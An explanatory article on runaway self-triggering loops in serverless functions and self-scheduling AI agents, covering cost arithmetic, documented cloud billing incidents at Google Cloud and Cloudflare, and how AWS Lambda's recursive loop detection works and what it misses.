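# Runaway self-triggering loops and their costs in serverless functions and AI agents

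## How can a program keep starting itself, and what does that cost?

A self-triggering loop is a fault in which a program's output starts the same program again. The program keeps running without further requests, and if each execution costs money, the bill grows until a limit or a person stops the loop. This is a familiar problem in serverless computing, where cloud providers run small pieces of code on demand and charge for each execution. It can also occur in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Some agents can now schedule their own later work, which is enough to make a loop possible.

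### A function that triggers itself

A serverless function is code that a cloud provider runs when some event occurs. The developer doesn't rent a machine, because the provider finds one each time and charges for the use. Lambda, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one such service. One execution of a function is called an invocation, and the event source or timer that starts it is called a trigger. Common triggers include a file arriving in a storage folder and a message arriving in a queue, where one program leaves messages for another to pick up.

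The owner of a website where people upload photographs may want a small version of each one. AWS's *Tutorial* for this task has the developer create a storage folder, which AWS calls a bucket, and a function that starts whenever a new image is added to that bucket. The function shrinks the image and saves the thumbnail in a second bucket.

If the developer saves the thumbnail in the first bucket instead, it starts the function again, because the trigger fires on every new file, whoever wrote it. The function then saves a thumbnail of the thumbnail, which starts it a third time. AWS's *Process Amazon S3 event notifications with Lambda* describes this by saying that the function "indirectly triggers itself".

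It's easy to use the same bucket for input and output by mistake. In the tutorial's code, the destination is just the source bucket's name with "-resized" added, and AWS elsewhere lists giving the source and target variables the same value as a common defect. A developer who sets up the trigger on AWS's web page has to tick a box acknowledging that using one bucket for both is a bad idea, but the tutorial's command-line route has no such step.

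A queue can cause the same kind of loop as a bucket. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes a function that writes a message to the queue that invokes it, so each invocation produces a message that triggers the next. A chain is a sequence of invocations, each caused by the one before.

The usual remedy is to write the thumbnails to a second bucket. If the files must share one, AWS suggests on its Compute Blog that the trigger fire only for file names that start with a certain prefix, or that the uploading program mark each original so that the function can exit when a file has no mark. With the mark, each upload invokes the function exactly twice, and the second invocation exits without doing any work. A function can therefore trigger itself harmlessly if something in it reliably ends the chain. AWS (2024) announced that since October 2024 Lambda has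 detected and stopped the bucket loop by default, so on that platform the thumbnail function is now more of a teaching example than a real danger. The costs below are for a loop that nothing stops.

### Why the same mistake is cheap on one machine

Infinite loops are as old as programming, but on a machine rented by the hour they hardly affect the bill. The worked examples on AWS's price list use a machine with four processors and 16 GB of memory at $0.1632 an hour. That comes to just under $4 a day, whether the machine sits idle or runs an infinite loop.

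An infinite loop inside a single Lambda invocation costs even less, because AWS cuts off a standard invocation after 15 minutes. AWS charges $0.0000166667 per gigabyte-second (one gigabyte of memory for one second) plus $0.20 per million requests, so a 1 GB function stuck for the full 15 minutes costs about 1.5 cents.

A chain gets around the 15-minute cutoff because the limit applies to each invocation separately, and each one finishes quickly. But a single chain isn't expensive either. If the thumbnail function has 1 GB of memory and takes one second, a chain running nonstop costs about 6 cents an hour, or $1.46 a day, which is less than the rented machine. The very large bills must have another cause, and there are two candidates.

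Automatic scaling lets many chains of self-triggered runs continue at the same time. When several events arrive together, Lambda starts more copies of the function, up to a default limit of 1,000 at once per account in each AWS region, according to AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*. It can add 1,000 copies every ten seconds. A single chain only ever occupies one copy, so scaling matters when there are many chains, and a loop tends to produce many. Every photograph that a user uploads starts its own endless chain. At 40 uploads an hour (an invented figure), the site has 1,000 chains running after 25 hours.

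A loop can reach the account's limit much faster if each invocation creates several more. Suppose the function saves three sizes of each image, so that every invocation creates three more. The number of new invocations or runs that each one creates is its fan-out. With a fan-out of three, the seventh step of the loop would contain 2,187 invocations, which is more than the account's limit. At one second per step, the loop would get there in well under a minute.

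A thousand copies with 1 GB of memory each cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day, before request charges. They use up Lambda's monthly free allowance of 400,000 gigabyte-seconds in less than seven minutes. All the functions in the account share a limit of 1,000 copies running at once, and the provider rejects further requests once they reach it. A loop in a forgotten test function can therefore take down a working product in the same account.

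The cost may also come from the other services the function uses. Storage, databases and data transfer are usually billed separately, and each pass through the loop adds to all of those charges. Good Tech Things' *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, a newsletter piece whose author worked at Google Cloud, contrasts a runaway function with a forgotten rented machine, whose cost rises by a few dollars an hour. The author writes that a runaway function can raise a developer's monthly bill from $5 to $50,000 overnight.

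Lambda's own charges couldn't reach that figure at the default limit. Even 1,000 copies with the largest memory setting, about 10 GB each, cost roughly $600 an hour, or less than $5,000 for an eight-hour night. The rest would have to come from other services, several regions at once or a higher limit. The same author makes a stronger claim, that a function that keeps downloading and re-uploading a file could run up a five-figure bill overnight with only one copy running at a time. If each invocation takes one second, the function would run 28,800 times in eight hours. To reach $10,000, each run would have to cost about 35 cents, with practically none of that going to Lambda. This could happen with very large files or an expensive outside service, but not with thumbnails. Both figures are illustrations, and the author gives no calculation for either, though real incidents have produced bills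 of a similar size. The example does correctly show that limiting simultaneous copies is a poor way to limit spending.

### Agents, and two kinds of loop

AI agents run in a loop by design. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent sends the model a prompt, and the model replies either with a final answer, which ends the loop, or with a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the reply requests a tool call, the agent carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. A run is the full session, from when the agent starts until it stops.

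Repetition inside a run is normal, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. A run becomes a problem when the model keeps calling tools without making progress. The cost per step may also rise, because the prompt gets longer each time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). After 100 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. The total sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin's solution is caching. If the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the model's work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Changing the list of available tools mid-conversation is enough to lose that saving.

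A stuck run in Codex can continue after its prompt would have outgrown the context window, the most text that a model can handle in one call. When the conversation passes a set length, the agent replaces it with a shorter version and carries on.

An agent can also repeat itself across separate runs. Each run ends properly, but before it ends the agent creates a follow-up job, which is a later run started by a timer, a queue entry or a message. If the follow-up job creates another, the runs form a chain, like the invocations in the thumbnail example.

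Products with this ability are on the market. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt can repeat at intervals, and Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* offers checking back on a long-running build as one use. There is also a self-paced mode. In that mode, as Anthropic explains, the model either sets its own next wakeup or ends the loop. If it does neither, the software schedules one fallback wakeup about 20 minutes later, and when that one also passes without rescheduling, the loop is over. (All this can happen within what Anthropic calls one session, but the agent has stopped and a timer starts it again, so each wakeup is a new run.)

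If an agent fails to report whether it has finished, the fallback rule limits the result to one extra run. The rule doesn't stop an agent that reschedules itself every time. For example, an agent might be waiting for a build that will never complete. At each wakeup it finds the build unfinished and sensibly schedules another check, so it loops indefinitely.

Anthropic also has a research preview of tasks that run in the cloud, even when the user's laptop is closed. A schedule, a web request or an event in a repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can start them, much as these triggers start serverless functions. A task that starts on a repository event and produces another event of the same kind could keep restarting itself, like the thumbnail function, unless the platform filters out events the agent causes.

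A limit on one run, such as the 15-minute cutoff, doesn't prevent that run from starting another. A cap of 200 tool calls will end a stuck run, but a chain in which each run makes five calls and stops will never reach it. Anyone who inspects a single run in that chain will see an agent that did a small job and finished.

### The arithmetic

For a single chain, in which every run creates exactly one more, the cost is

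bill = price per run × (elapsed time ÷ interval between runs).

The fan-out can vary. An agent might create no follow-up job on one occasion and two on another. If each run creates m new runs on average and there are no limits, one original run leads to an average of m runs in the first generation, m² in the second, and mⁿ in generation n. The expected total, including the original run, is 1 + m + m² + m³ and so on.

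If m is below 1, this sum is finite and equals 1/(1 − m). (Multiplying the sum by m removes its first term, which is 1, so the sum minus m times the sum is 1.) An agent that creates a follow-up job in nine runs out of ten has m = 0.9 and an expected total of 10 runs. At m = 0.99, the expected total is 100. When m is close to 1, a small increase in how often an agent reschedules itself can therefore multiply the bill by ten, even though every chain still ends.

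If m is above 1, the generations grow. With m = 1.1, generation 50 holds about 117 runs on average, and the total up to that point is about 1,280. Generation 100 holds nearly 13,800.

When each run triggers an average of exactly one more, whether the runs ever stop depends on how that number varies. A job that always reschedules itself once never ends. If a job instead creates two follow-ups half the time and none the other half, its runs are certain to stop eventually, but that can take a very long time, and the expected total number of runs is infinite.

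A program can average more than one follow-up job per run and still usually stop by itself, so a few tests can miss a runaway loop. Suppose each run creates two follow-up jobs with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.45, independently of the others. The average is 1.1, yet about 9 out of 11 chains of runs die out, most of them quickly, while the other two grow without limit. A developer who tries the agent five times has better than a one in three chance of seeing nothing wrong. This calculation is only a rough guide for real agents, whose runs are probably not independent, since whatever confuses one run is likely to confuse the next.

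On Lambda, the loop stops growing when the account reaches its limit of 1,000 concurrent copies. The bill then keeps rising at a constant rate, equal to the cost of running that many copies. A larger fan-out mainly makes the loop reach the limit sooner.

The bill thus depends on the price per run, the rate at which runs follow each other, the fan-out, and the delay before someone stops the loop. The table shows two examples, each a single chain. All its figures are invented round numbers, and the price per run includes everything the run uses.

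| | Fast, cheap function | Slow, expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per run | $0.001 | $2 |
| Rate | 10 per second | 1 every 20 minutes |
| Fan-out | 1 | 1 |
| Delay before someone stops it | 12 hours | 3 days |
| Number of runs | 432,000 | 216 |
| Bill | $432 | $432 |

The two loops cost the same, but the function's would be easier to notice. Its 432,000 invocations would show up as a spike on any graph of activity, while the agent's 216 runs, three an hour over a long weekend, could easily pass for ordinary use.

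Halving the delay before someone stops the loop halves the bill when the fan-out is 1, and saves more than half when the fan-out is higher. If the $2 agent has a fan-out of 1.1 and runs for 50 generations of 20 minutes each, or a little under 17 hours, the expected bill is about $2,560, compared with $102 for the single chain over the same period. If someone stops it after 25 generations, the expected bill is about $218, so more than nine-tenths of the $2,560 comes from the last 25 generations.

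## What happened in the documented cloud incidents?

Two developers have published enough detail about their runaway loops for readers to check the arithmetic behind the bills. A loop on Google Cloud in 2020 led to a bill of almost $72,000, and one on Cloudflare in 2026 led to an invoice for $34,895. Google's database prices account for nearly all of the $72,000, but the Cloudflare invoice is much harder to explain.

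### Milkie Way's scraper

In March 2020, Milkie Way, a start-up with seven engineers and trainees, was days away from releasing Announce, a web service that shows people announcements near them on a map (Brown, 2021, *How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill for 2 Hours*). To have announcements on the map at launch, the team wrote a scraper, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more pages. The company's founder, Sudeep Chauhan, tells the story in *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*.

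The team began on Google's counterpart to Lambda, Cloud Functions, which stopped each execution after about nine minutes. That was too short for one execution to work through a long list of links. Chauhan therefore proposed splitting up the work on Cloud Run, another Google service, which starts copies of a program as requests come in. Whenever the scraper found a link, it sent it back to the same service as a new request. Each request covered a single page, so none ran long enough to time out.

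Unlike the thumbnail function, which triggers itself by mistake, Milkie Way's scraper was designed to trigger itself. The loop was expensive, but the team adopted it as a fairly natural workaround for a time limit, the one limit they had run into.

The scraper had no stopping rule and no check for pages it had already visited, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it running forever. Such a check would have made it fetch each page only once, but the web is so large that it would still have needed a limit on the number of pages, or on the number of links to follow from the starting page.

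Web pages usually contain many links, so each request probably triggered many more. If each page had 20 links (an invented figure), the third generation would contain 8,000 requests and the fourth 160,000. The team had kept Cloud Run's default settings, which allowed 1,000 copies of the program with 80 requests in each, or 80,000 requests at once. At 20 links per page, the scraper would have reached that limit in its fourth generation.

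### Where the $72,000 came from

The scraper stored its results in Firestore, a Google database that charged $0.06 per 100,000 reads. Chauhan counted 116 billion reads and 33 million writes. The reads alone cost

116,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.06 = $69,600.

Brown gives the exact number of database reads, 116,222,164,695, which raises their calculated cost to $69,733, or about 97% of the bill. That leaves a little over $2,000 for everything else, including 16,022 hours of computing time, so the computing can't have cost more than about 14 cents an hour. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which suggested that a loop would have to run up charges in another service to get this expensive.

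The test could plausibly have made 116 billion reads. Chauhan puts the peak at about a billion reads a minute, which would reach that total in just under two hours. Spread over 80,000 simultaneous requests, the peak rate is only about 200 reads a second for each. There were about 3,500 reads for every write, so the program was probably rereading stored records far more often than it saved new ones, though Chauhan doesn't explain why.

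### A $7 budget and a day's delay

The team thought it had limited the possible damage. Chauhan had set a budget of $7 for the project and kept Firebase, the Google product that includes the database, on its free plan. He thought that, at worst, the scraper would use up the free plan's daily allowance and the database would stop.

Neither precaution worked. The budget was a budget alert, which sends a notice but doesn't stop spending. Google still uses the word this way, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for cost-optimized Cloud Run services* warns that a budget is "not a hard spending cap". The free plan would have stopped the loop once it used up the free allowance. But Chauhan had attached a payment card to use Cloud Run, and Google automatically moved the Firebase project to a paid plan. He hadn't expected this upgrade, which removed his only spending cap.

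After a few manual requests, the team left the scraper running, and nothing looked wrong that day. The next day, Friday 27 March, Chauhan found three emails from Google, sent minutes apart. Google had upgraded the Firebase project, the project had exceeded its budget, and his card, which had a $100 limit, had been declined.

When Chauhan first looked at the billing page, it showed about $5,000. Five minutes later it showed $15,000, and after 20 minutes $25,000. He didn't know whether the figure would stop rising, so the team turned off billing and closed every service. The figure stopped just under $72,000 about two hours after he first looked.

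Chauhan was probably watching old charges arrive. He said Google's billing data ran about a day behind, which is why a test that had looked fine on Thursday became a crisis on Friday. Firebase's usage page was also more than a day late. When the invoice came in, the page still showed 42,000 reads and writes, which was within the free plan's daily limit.

Brown's timeline differs, with the warning emails arriving two hours into the test. That doesn't account for the billing delay, and Chauhan's version is first-hand, so his is the better one to follow. His version also makes the "two hours" in both headlines a little misleading. The figure on the billing page took two hours to climb, and the reads may have taken about as long, but some copies of the scraper kept running slowly for much longer. The team had concluded from the logs that the requests had stopped.

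The loop hurt the whole company. Milkie Way paid for all its Google projects with one card, so when the card failed, Google suspended every project, three days before the planned launch. The company couldn't pay the bill, so Chauhan studied bankruptcy law and contacted a dozen law firms. He also wrote a long incident report for Google. Google took about ten days to respond and eventually waived the charge. Announce launched at the end of November, after a redesign.

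Chauhan calculates that a maximum of two copies instead of 1,000 would have made the $72,000 bill 500 times smaller. That would be $144, if the loop had run no longer than it did. At that slower rate, the scraper would have cost about $72 an hour, so a day's delay in the billing data would have cost the start-up roughly $1,700, still far less than the actual bill.

Google Cloud has since introduced a spending cap in public preview. Customers can set a monthly limit for one service in one project, and Google blocks further billable use of that service once the recorded costs reach the limit.

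### An alarm that set another alarm

The Cloudflare loop ran on Durable Objects and needed no web pages, uploads or users. Durable Objects are small programs that each have their own storage. Cloudflare can remove an idle object from memory and start it again when it is needed. An object can also set an alarm, a timer that wakes it later.

The developer was building an AI agent on this system. The agent's start-up handler, the code that runs whenever the object starts, set a new alarm. This would be harmless on a rented machine, where start-up code runs once at boot, but a Durable Object may start up again every time it wakes. The alarm woke the object, the start-up handler set another alarm, and the object went idle until the new alarm woke it again.

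More than 60 preview deployments were running this code. A preview deployment is a live copy of an application that developers use to test a proposed change before releasing it. Each copy could have its own objects and its own chain of alarms, just as each upload starts a new chain in the thumbnail example, and could keep running after everyone had stopped looking at it. The loop ran for about eight days, until the developer fixed the code on 11 April 2026. By then the bill was $34,895.

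Having the handler check for a pending alarm before it sets one prevents duplicates, but it may not end the chain. If the alarm that triggered the handler no longer counts as pending when the handler runs, the check finds no alarm and the handler sets another. A safer handler would set an alarm only when there is work left to do, so an object with no users would stay idle.

Although the program was an AI agent, a fixed line of code created this loop by scheduling the follow-up jobs, with no decision by a model. The same line would have caused the same chain in a program without a model. The incident is therefore evidence about self-setting timers, which agents also use, but not about how often a model would keep rescheduling itself.

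### Does the Cloudflare bill add up?

The developer reported about 930 billion row reads a day, where a row is one record in a database table. If 60 objects each woke once a minute, they would wake 60 × 1,440 = 86,400 times a day, and each wake-up would have to read about 10.8 million rows. That's a strange amount for an application that nobody was using. A badly written query can reread a table many times, but the faulty line only set an alarm, so it can't explain the reads by itself.

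The invoice doesn't match the number of reads either. Cloudflare charges $0.001 per million rows read after the first 25 billion each month. Eight days at 930 billion reads a day would cost about $7,415, roughly a fifth of the invoice.

If each object had woken once a minute, the alarms themselves would have added almost nothing to the bill. Cloudflare bills each alarm that goes off as a request, at $0.15 per million, and each alarm set as a row written, at $1 per million. In eight days, 60 objects would have used about 691,000 of each, within the monthly allowances of one million requests and 50 million rows written. Cloudflare also charges for the time an object spends active, or idle in memory but unable to hibernate. That charge would have been only about $62 even if none of the 60 objects had ever slept.

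So at least one assumption must be wrong. The table shows two changes that would bring the total up to the invoiced amount. Its figures use the reported number of reads for all eight days, assuming that each wake-up set one alarm.

| Assumption | Wake-ups per day | Rows read per wake-up | Eight-day cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 objects, each waking once a minute | 86,400 | 10.8 million | about $7,500 |
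| 60 objects, each waking 576 times a second | 3 billion | about 310 | about $34,900 |
| 24,600 objects, each waking once a minute and never sleeping | 35 million | about 26,000 | about $34,900 |

The lower two rows were calculated to match the invoice, so the match is not evidence for either one. They do show what would have to be true for the developer's figures to be correct.

Very fast wake-ups seem the more plausible explanation. Reading 310 rows at start-up is ordinary, and Cloudflare's soft limit for one object is 1,000 requests a second, so 576 wake-ups a second is possible if the limit applies to alarms in the same way. An alarm might go off that quickly if it was set for a time that had already arrived. In that case, most of the bill, about $23,800, would have come from repeatedly writing the next alarm.

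If there were instead 24,600 objects, each preview would have had about 400, which seems like a lot for an application without users. It is also possible that the agent wrote billions of rows for an unrelated reason, or that the invoice included other Cloudflare products. Settling this would require the daily counts of alarms and rows written.

It is unclear whether the developer had to pay or what Cloudflare thinks caused the reads. On 13 April, two days after the fix, Cloudflare's *Introducing Billable Usage dashboard and Budget alerts* (2026) announced a page with daily charges and an optional alert. The incident probably didn't prompt these tools, because two days is too short to build them.

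In July, Cloudflare also began turning on a $10 budget alert for eligible accounts that had none (*Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts*, 2026). It later added spending limits that can block Durable Objects altogether, although spending can exceed the limit before the block takes effect (*Set spending limits for Workers and Durable Objects*).

As with Milkie Way, the paying customer had less protection than free users. Cloudflare's free plan already had a hard stop, which makes row reads fail once an account has used five million in a day. At the reported rate, the loop would have reached that limit in about half a second.

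### Slower and smaller cases

An alarm loop can also cost so little that the bill looks normal. In *A Durable Object I thought was idle cost me $40/mo*, 강해수 describes an object whose alarm handler processed a queue and then set the next alarm for 30 seconds later, even if the queue had been empty. Fifteen objects doing this woke up a total of 43,200 times a day, and the bill was about $40 for the month.

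강해수 blames the time charges. A database table lacked an index (a lookup structure that lets a database find rows without scanning them all), and the average alarm went from 12 to 340 milliseconds overnight. But at Cloudflare's list prices, 1.3 million alarms a month at 340 milliseconds each would still fall well within the time allowance, and the requests would cost 15 cents. Slow starts don't explain the difference, because each one would have had to last about 20 seconds. The $40 makes more sense if something kept the objects in memory for around two-thirds of the month, since Cloudflare charges for that idle time when an object can't hibernate.

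Once the developer looked, it took less than two minutes of watching a live log of the alarms to find the loop. The developer had no reason to look earlier because the objects received no traffic and seemed idle.

Repeated work can be expensive even when no program triggers itself. In January 2026, a timer on Cloudflare regularly started a program that processed Australian heritage records in batches. The program didn't record which batches it had finished, so it processed the same one each time. Schram reports in *My $5/month Cloudflare bill hit $4,868 because of an infinite loop* that the account made about 3.5 billion database writes in four days, compared with its normal rate of about 200 an hour. A separate bug earlier that month had added another 910 million writes.

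A timer started each run regardless of what the previous run had done, so this wasn't a self-triggering loop, although the title calls it an infinite loop. The runs couldn't multiply, and removing the timer would have stopped them all. The bill was large because each run did a huge amount of needless work. A detector that looks only for programs triggering themselves, such as the one AWS runs on Lambda, would not have caught the problem.

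Cloudflare's final invoice was $4,586.64, a little below Schram's estimate. He sent support a daily breakdown of the writes and an explanation of both bugs. While the company's engineers were considering the case, its automated billing system disabled two of his services for non-payment. Cloudflare waived the full amount 18 days after he first asked.

### What the incidents have in common

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the people who received the bills. They had good reasons to be accurate, since they were asking for refunds or warning others, but their own code had failed. Neither Google nor Cloudflare has published its own account, so outsiders cannot check the usage figures against the provider's records.

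The sample is also skewed. People are more likely to write about a $72,000 bill that nearly bankrupts a start-up than a $40 bill, which usually gets paid without anyone asking why. Large companies probably have expensive loops that they never write about. Chauhan mentions seeing mistakes worth millions of dollars during his six and a half years at Google. We can learn from these cases how a loop produces a bill, but we can't use them to estimate how often loops happen, what a typical one costs, or, from the two waivers, the chance of having a bill waived.

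Database operations made up nearly all of the cost in the Milkie Way and Schram cases, and probably in the $34,895 case as well. A developer watching only the number of running copies, or the cost of computing time, would have missed most of the cost.

An alert for failed executions would not have detected the loops, because every execution succeeded. Schram found no errors in his logs, and the alarm handlers ran as written. The useful warning sign was the volume of activity, such as a billion writes from an account that usually makes a few thousand a day.

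Checking the usage figures daily would have helped more with slow loops than with fast ones. Milkie Way's scraper may have run up most of its bill in about two hours, long before the billing data arrived, so checking the bill more often would not have helped. The expensive Cloudflare cases lasted four and eight days, so someone who checked usage every morning could have stopped them before most of the money was spent.

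Milkie Way's scraper and the Cloudflare alarms also did not count how many steps a chain had run. The scraper's requests to itself contained a web address but no history, so nothing in a request showed its position in the chain.

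## How does AWS Lambda detect a recursive loop, and what does it miss?

Lambda passes a record called lineage along with each event, showing what caused the event and how many steps came before it. The requests from Milkie Way's scraper had no such record. Lambda uses lineage to stop a function after one original event has led to about 16 invocations of it. AWS calls this recursive loop detection because the function's output leads back to the function. The feature is free and on by default.

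### An order that returns to its own queue

In *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande explain the detector with an example order-processing system. New orders arrive in a queue on SQS, AWS's message queue service. A function updates each order and should send the result to a second queue. Because someone configured the wrong queue, the function sends the updated order back to the first one and triggers itself.

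The first order arrives with no count of earlier runs. Lambda starts the function, which updates the order and passes it to the AWS SDK, the software library that programs use to communicate with AWS's services. The SDK sends the order as a message and adds 1 to a count in its tracing header, a line of text sent with the message. When the message comes back through the queue, the function runs again and sends a message with a count one higher. Once the count passes 16, Lambda does not start the function.

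Each trip around the loop produces a new message, possibly with different contents, so SQS has no basis for treating it as a repeat. Only the header connects the messages. AWS already used this header for X-Ray, a service that lets developers follow a request through a system, and added an entry to it for loop detection. The detector works even when X-Ray tracing is off.

Puthran and colleagues give the sample entry `Lineage=43e12f0f:5`. The part before the colon is a hash, a short code computed from the identity of a resource, in this case the function. The 5 is the number of times the same event has invoked this function. Because the count applies to one function, a long chain alone doesn't trigger the detector. If a message passed through 40 different functions once each, none would come near the limit. AWS may change the format and tells developers not to build anything that depends on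 it.

The exact limit is a little unclear. Puthran and colleagues write in one place that Lambda acts after 16 invocations and in another that it stops the next invocation after more than 16. AWS now says "approximately 16" in its documentation. The difference hardly affects the bill, but a developer whose chain needs exactly 16 steps can't count on all of them running.

Sixteen invocations of the earlier thumbnail function cost less than three hundredths of a cent. At 40 uploads an hour, the website would have 640 invocations an hour instead of a growing number of endless chains. (The count limits the length of a chain but not its fan-out, so a function that branches can still run far more than 16 times in total.)

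Sixteen repetitions can still do harm. If the order function charges the customer's card each time it runs, the customer may pay 16 times before Lambda stops the loop.

### What happens to the refused order

Lambda's event source mapping collects messages from the SQS queue and invokes the function with them. When Lambda refuses an invocation, it returns a `RecursiveInvocationException` to the mapping. SQS then handles the message like any other that a program failed to process. The message becomes available again, the mapping retries it, and Lambda refuses it again.

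SQS ends these retries using a different count, the number of times it has handed out each message. The developer can set a maximum, and SQS moves any message that exceeds it to a dead-letter queue, a separate queue for messages that no program could process. The function's code doesn't run during any of the refused attempts.

These retries don't add to the lineage count, which is sensible because an order that fails 20 times while a database is down isn't in a loop. A maximum on retries can't catch a loop by itself, because each invocation in the loop succeeds and writes a new message, whose retry count starts over.

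AWS tells developers to attach the dead-letter queue to the source queue rather than to the function, because a function's dead-letter queue only handles events from the function's own internal queue. If the source queue has no dead-letter queue, SQS keeps redelivering the refused message until it reaches the queue's age limit, which is four days by default.

S3 (AWS's file storage) and SNS (which passes each message to a list of subscribers) send events directly to the function, without an event source mapping. If Lambda refuses one of these events, it sends it to a dead-letter queue or another failure destination, provided the developer has set one up. If that destination triggers the same function, the refused events will start a second loop, which Lambda will also stop unless the developer has turned detection off.

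Lambda can also refuse healthy orders. The mapping can deliver several messages to the function in one batch, and according to Puthran and colleagues, Lambda then uses the highest count in the batch and refuses the whole batch if that count exceeds 16. Suppose a function deliberately returns an order to the queue whenever an item is out of stock. Once one order has gone around about 16 times, Lambda will refuse it along with the nine new orders in its batch. Those nine go back to the queue and may succeed in another batch, but each refusal uses up one of their permitted attempts. If the maximum is low, some of them could end up in the dead-letter queue.

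When Lambda refuses an invocation, it immediately returns an error to the caller and records the refusal in a metric, `RecursiveInvocationsDropped`. AWS also sends an email and posts a notice on its Health Dashboard, but warns that these can take up to 3.5 hours. It sends at most one email per function in 24 hours, to the account's primary contact and alternate operations contact, who may not be the people who wrote the function.

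A late notice matters less here than it did for Milkie Way, because Lambda has already stopped the chain by the time the email arrives. However, the orders in the dead-letter queue stay unprocessed until somebody checks it.

A developer who wants to know sooner can set an alarm on the metric. Ngai and Murari, in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*, recommend one that goes off when the number of refusals is greater than zero. But the command they give uses "greater than or equal to", so a reported zero would also set it off. Changing the comparison to "greater than" would fix this.

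After the alarm goes off, AWS suggests setting the function's concurrency, the number of copies that may run at once, to zero. This keeps the function from starting while the developer fixes the code. A developer can see the whole sequence safely by installing the sample application that Puthran and colleagues provide. Its function writes to its own queue, and after a single test order, the metric should show one record.

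### Which loops the count can follow

The detector works only if every service in the loop passes the count along. AWS's current documentation lists SQS, SNS, S3 and custom event buses in EventBridge, a service that routes events between programs, as supported. Lambda also detects loops made up only of functions that invoke each other. It can't detect a loop that goes through DynamoDB, an AWS database that can start a function whenever a record changes.

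| Loop | Does Lambda stop it? |
|---|---|
| A function writes to the SQS queue that triggers it | Yes |
| Two functions trigger each other through two SQS queues | Yes |
| A function saves a file in the S3 bucket that triggers it | Yes |
| A function updates the DynamoDB table that triggers it | No |
| A function writes to its own SQS queue with an outdated AWS library | No |
| A function calls its own web address with an ordinary web request | Probably not |
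| A function sets a timer for its own next start in EventBridge Scheduler | Probably not |

The last two answers are inferences from AWS's list, which mentions neither web requests nor timers.

Lambda can miss a loop if even one service in it is unsupported. Suppose function A writes to an SQS queue that starts function B, and B updates a DynamoDB table that starts A. The queue passes the invocation count along, but the table doesn't, so the loop can continue indefinitely. For such cases, AWS advises setting alarms for unusual activity or spending, which notify someone but don't stop the loop.

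The requirement for a recent library is easy to overlook because an outdated one still sends messages. The minimum version depends on the programming language, for example boto3 1.24.46 for Python and version 2.20.81 of AWS's Java library for Java 17. Lambda includes the library in its Python and Node.js environments, and if that copy is too old, the developer can package a newer one with the function.

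The detector would probably have missed both of the largest loops in the previous section if they had run on Lambda. Milkie Way's scraper called itself by web request, and even if it had used a queue, it could have followed links about 16 deep before Lambda stopped it. The closest match to the Cloudflare alarms would be a function that schedules its own next run with EventBridge Scheduler, which starts tasks at chosen times. Scheduler is in the same product family as the event buses, but AWS's list covers only the buses.

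Even for the buses, the coverage isn't entirely clear. AWS's *What Is Amazon EventBridge?* describes two products, a newer "Custom Event Bus" and a "Custom Event Bus - Classic" that remains available. The Lambda documentation uses only the term "Custom event buses", which could mean either or both. A team that relies on one of them would be wise to test whether Lambda detects a deliberate loop through it, after limiting the function to one copy at a time.

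### Three years of extensions

AWS (2023) launched the detector on July 13, 2023, in 21 regions. At first it covered SQS, SNS and functions that invoke each other directly. AWS added S3 on October 9, 2024. For almost 15 months, then, the detector would have missed the thumbnail loop, probably the most familiar example of the problem.

The detector reached all commercial regions on August 31, 2026, according to AWS (2026). A copy of the documentation from June shows that it already covered every commercial region except Mexico (Central) and Asia Pacific (New Zealand). AWS extended it to its Europe Sovereign Cloud on September 10 (AWS, 2026).

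AWS doesn't seem to have announced the addition of EventBridge, so its date has to be inferred from the documentation. On June 7, 2026, the main documentation listed only SQS, S3 and SNS, so EventBridge appeared there later. The Sovereign Cloud edition listed the same three services on August 20, so if the two editions were in step, EventBridge probably appeared in the main one after that date. The announcements of August 31 and September 10 don't narrow the date further, because they name the three older services only as examples.

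### A legitimate chain that Lambda stopped

One AWS customer used two Lambda functions to collect data from an outside service that delivered it in pages, each with a marker for the next page. The first function fetched a page and put the marker in a queue, which started the second function. The second function fetched the next page and put the new marker in the first function's queue. The functions were supposed to alternate until there were no more pages, but after AWS introduced loop detection, they stopped after the 16th execution.

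The customer couldn't see why, since neither function wrote to its own queue. But each function triggered itself through the other, and the lineage count covers indirect triggers. If Lambda counts each function separately, as AWS's description implies, the pair should have fetched about 32 pages before stopping. The customer doesn't say whether the 16 executions were of one function or both combined.

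This chain had no fault. Each invocation fetched new data, and the chain would have ended at the last page. Lambda stopped it because the detector only counts repeated invocations. The count doesn't show whether the next invocation will make progress or whether the chain is about to finish. For a user of the data, this could be worse than an obvious crash, because every invocation before Lambda stopped the chain succeeded and only the later pages were missing.

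A higher limit would reduce such false alarms, and Lambda's own charges would still be affordable, since even 1,000 invocations of the thumbnail function cost less than two cents. But with a limit of 1,000, a real loop would repeat its side effects 1,000 times, including any card payments or expensive database queries. Analyzing the code instead of counting invocations wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

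The customer also reported that an identical setup in AWS's Ohio region kept running with a count far above 16 in its header, while the one in Northern Virginia stopped. AWS had listed both regions at launch, and the customer had never asked for an exemption in Ohio. The count was evidently increasing there, but Lambda wasn't refusing the invocations. AWS may have been introducing the refusals gradually, but that's a guess.

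At the time, a customer could turn off detection only for a whole account, by writing to AWS Support. Ngai and Murari announced a setting for individual functions, which AWS News Feed (2024), a site that collects AWS announcements, dates to August 20, 2024. The setting came seven weeks before S3 joined the list. Adding any service to the list can interrupt chains that people built on purpose, so it makes sense that AWS first gave them a way to exempt those chains.

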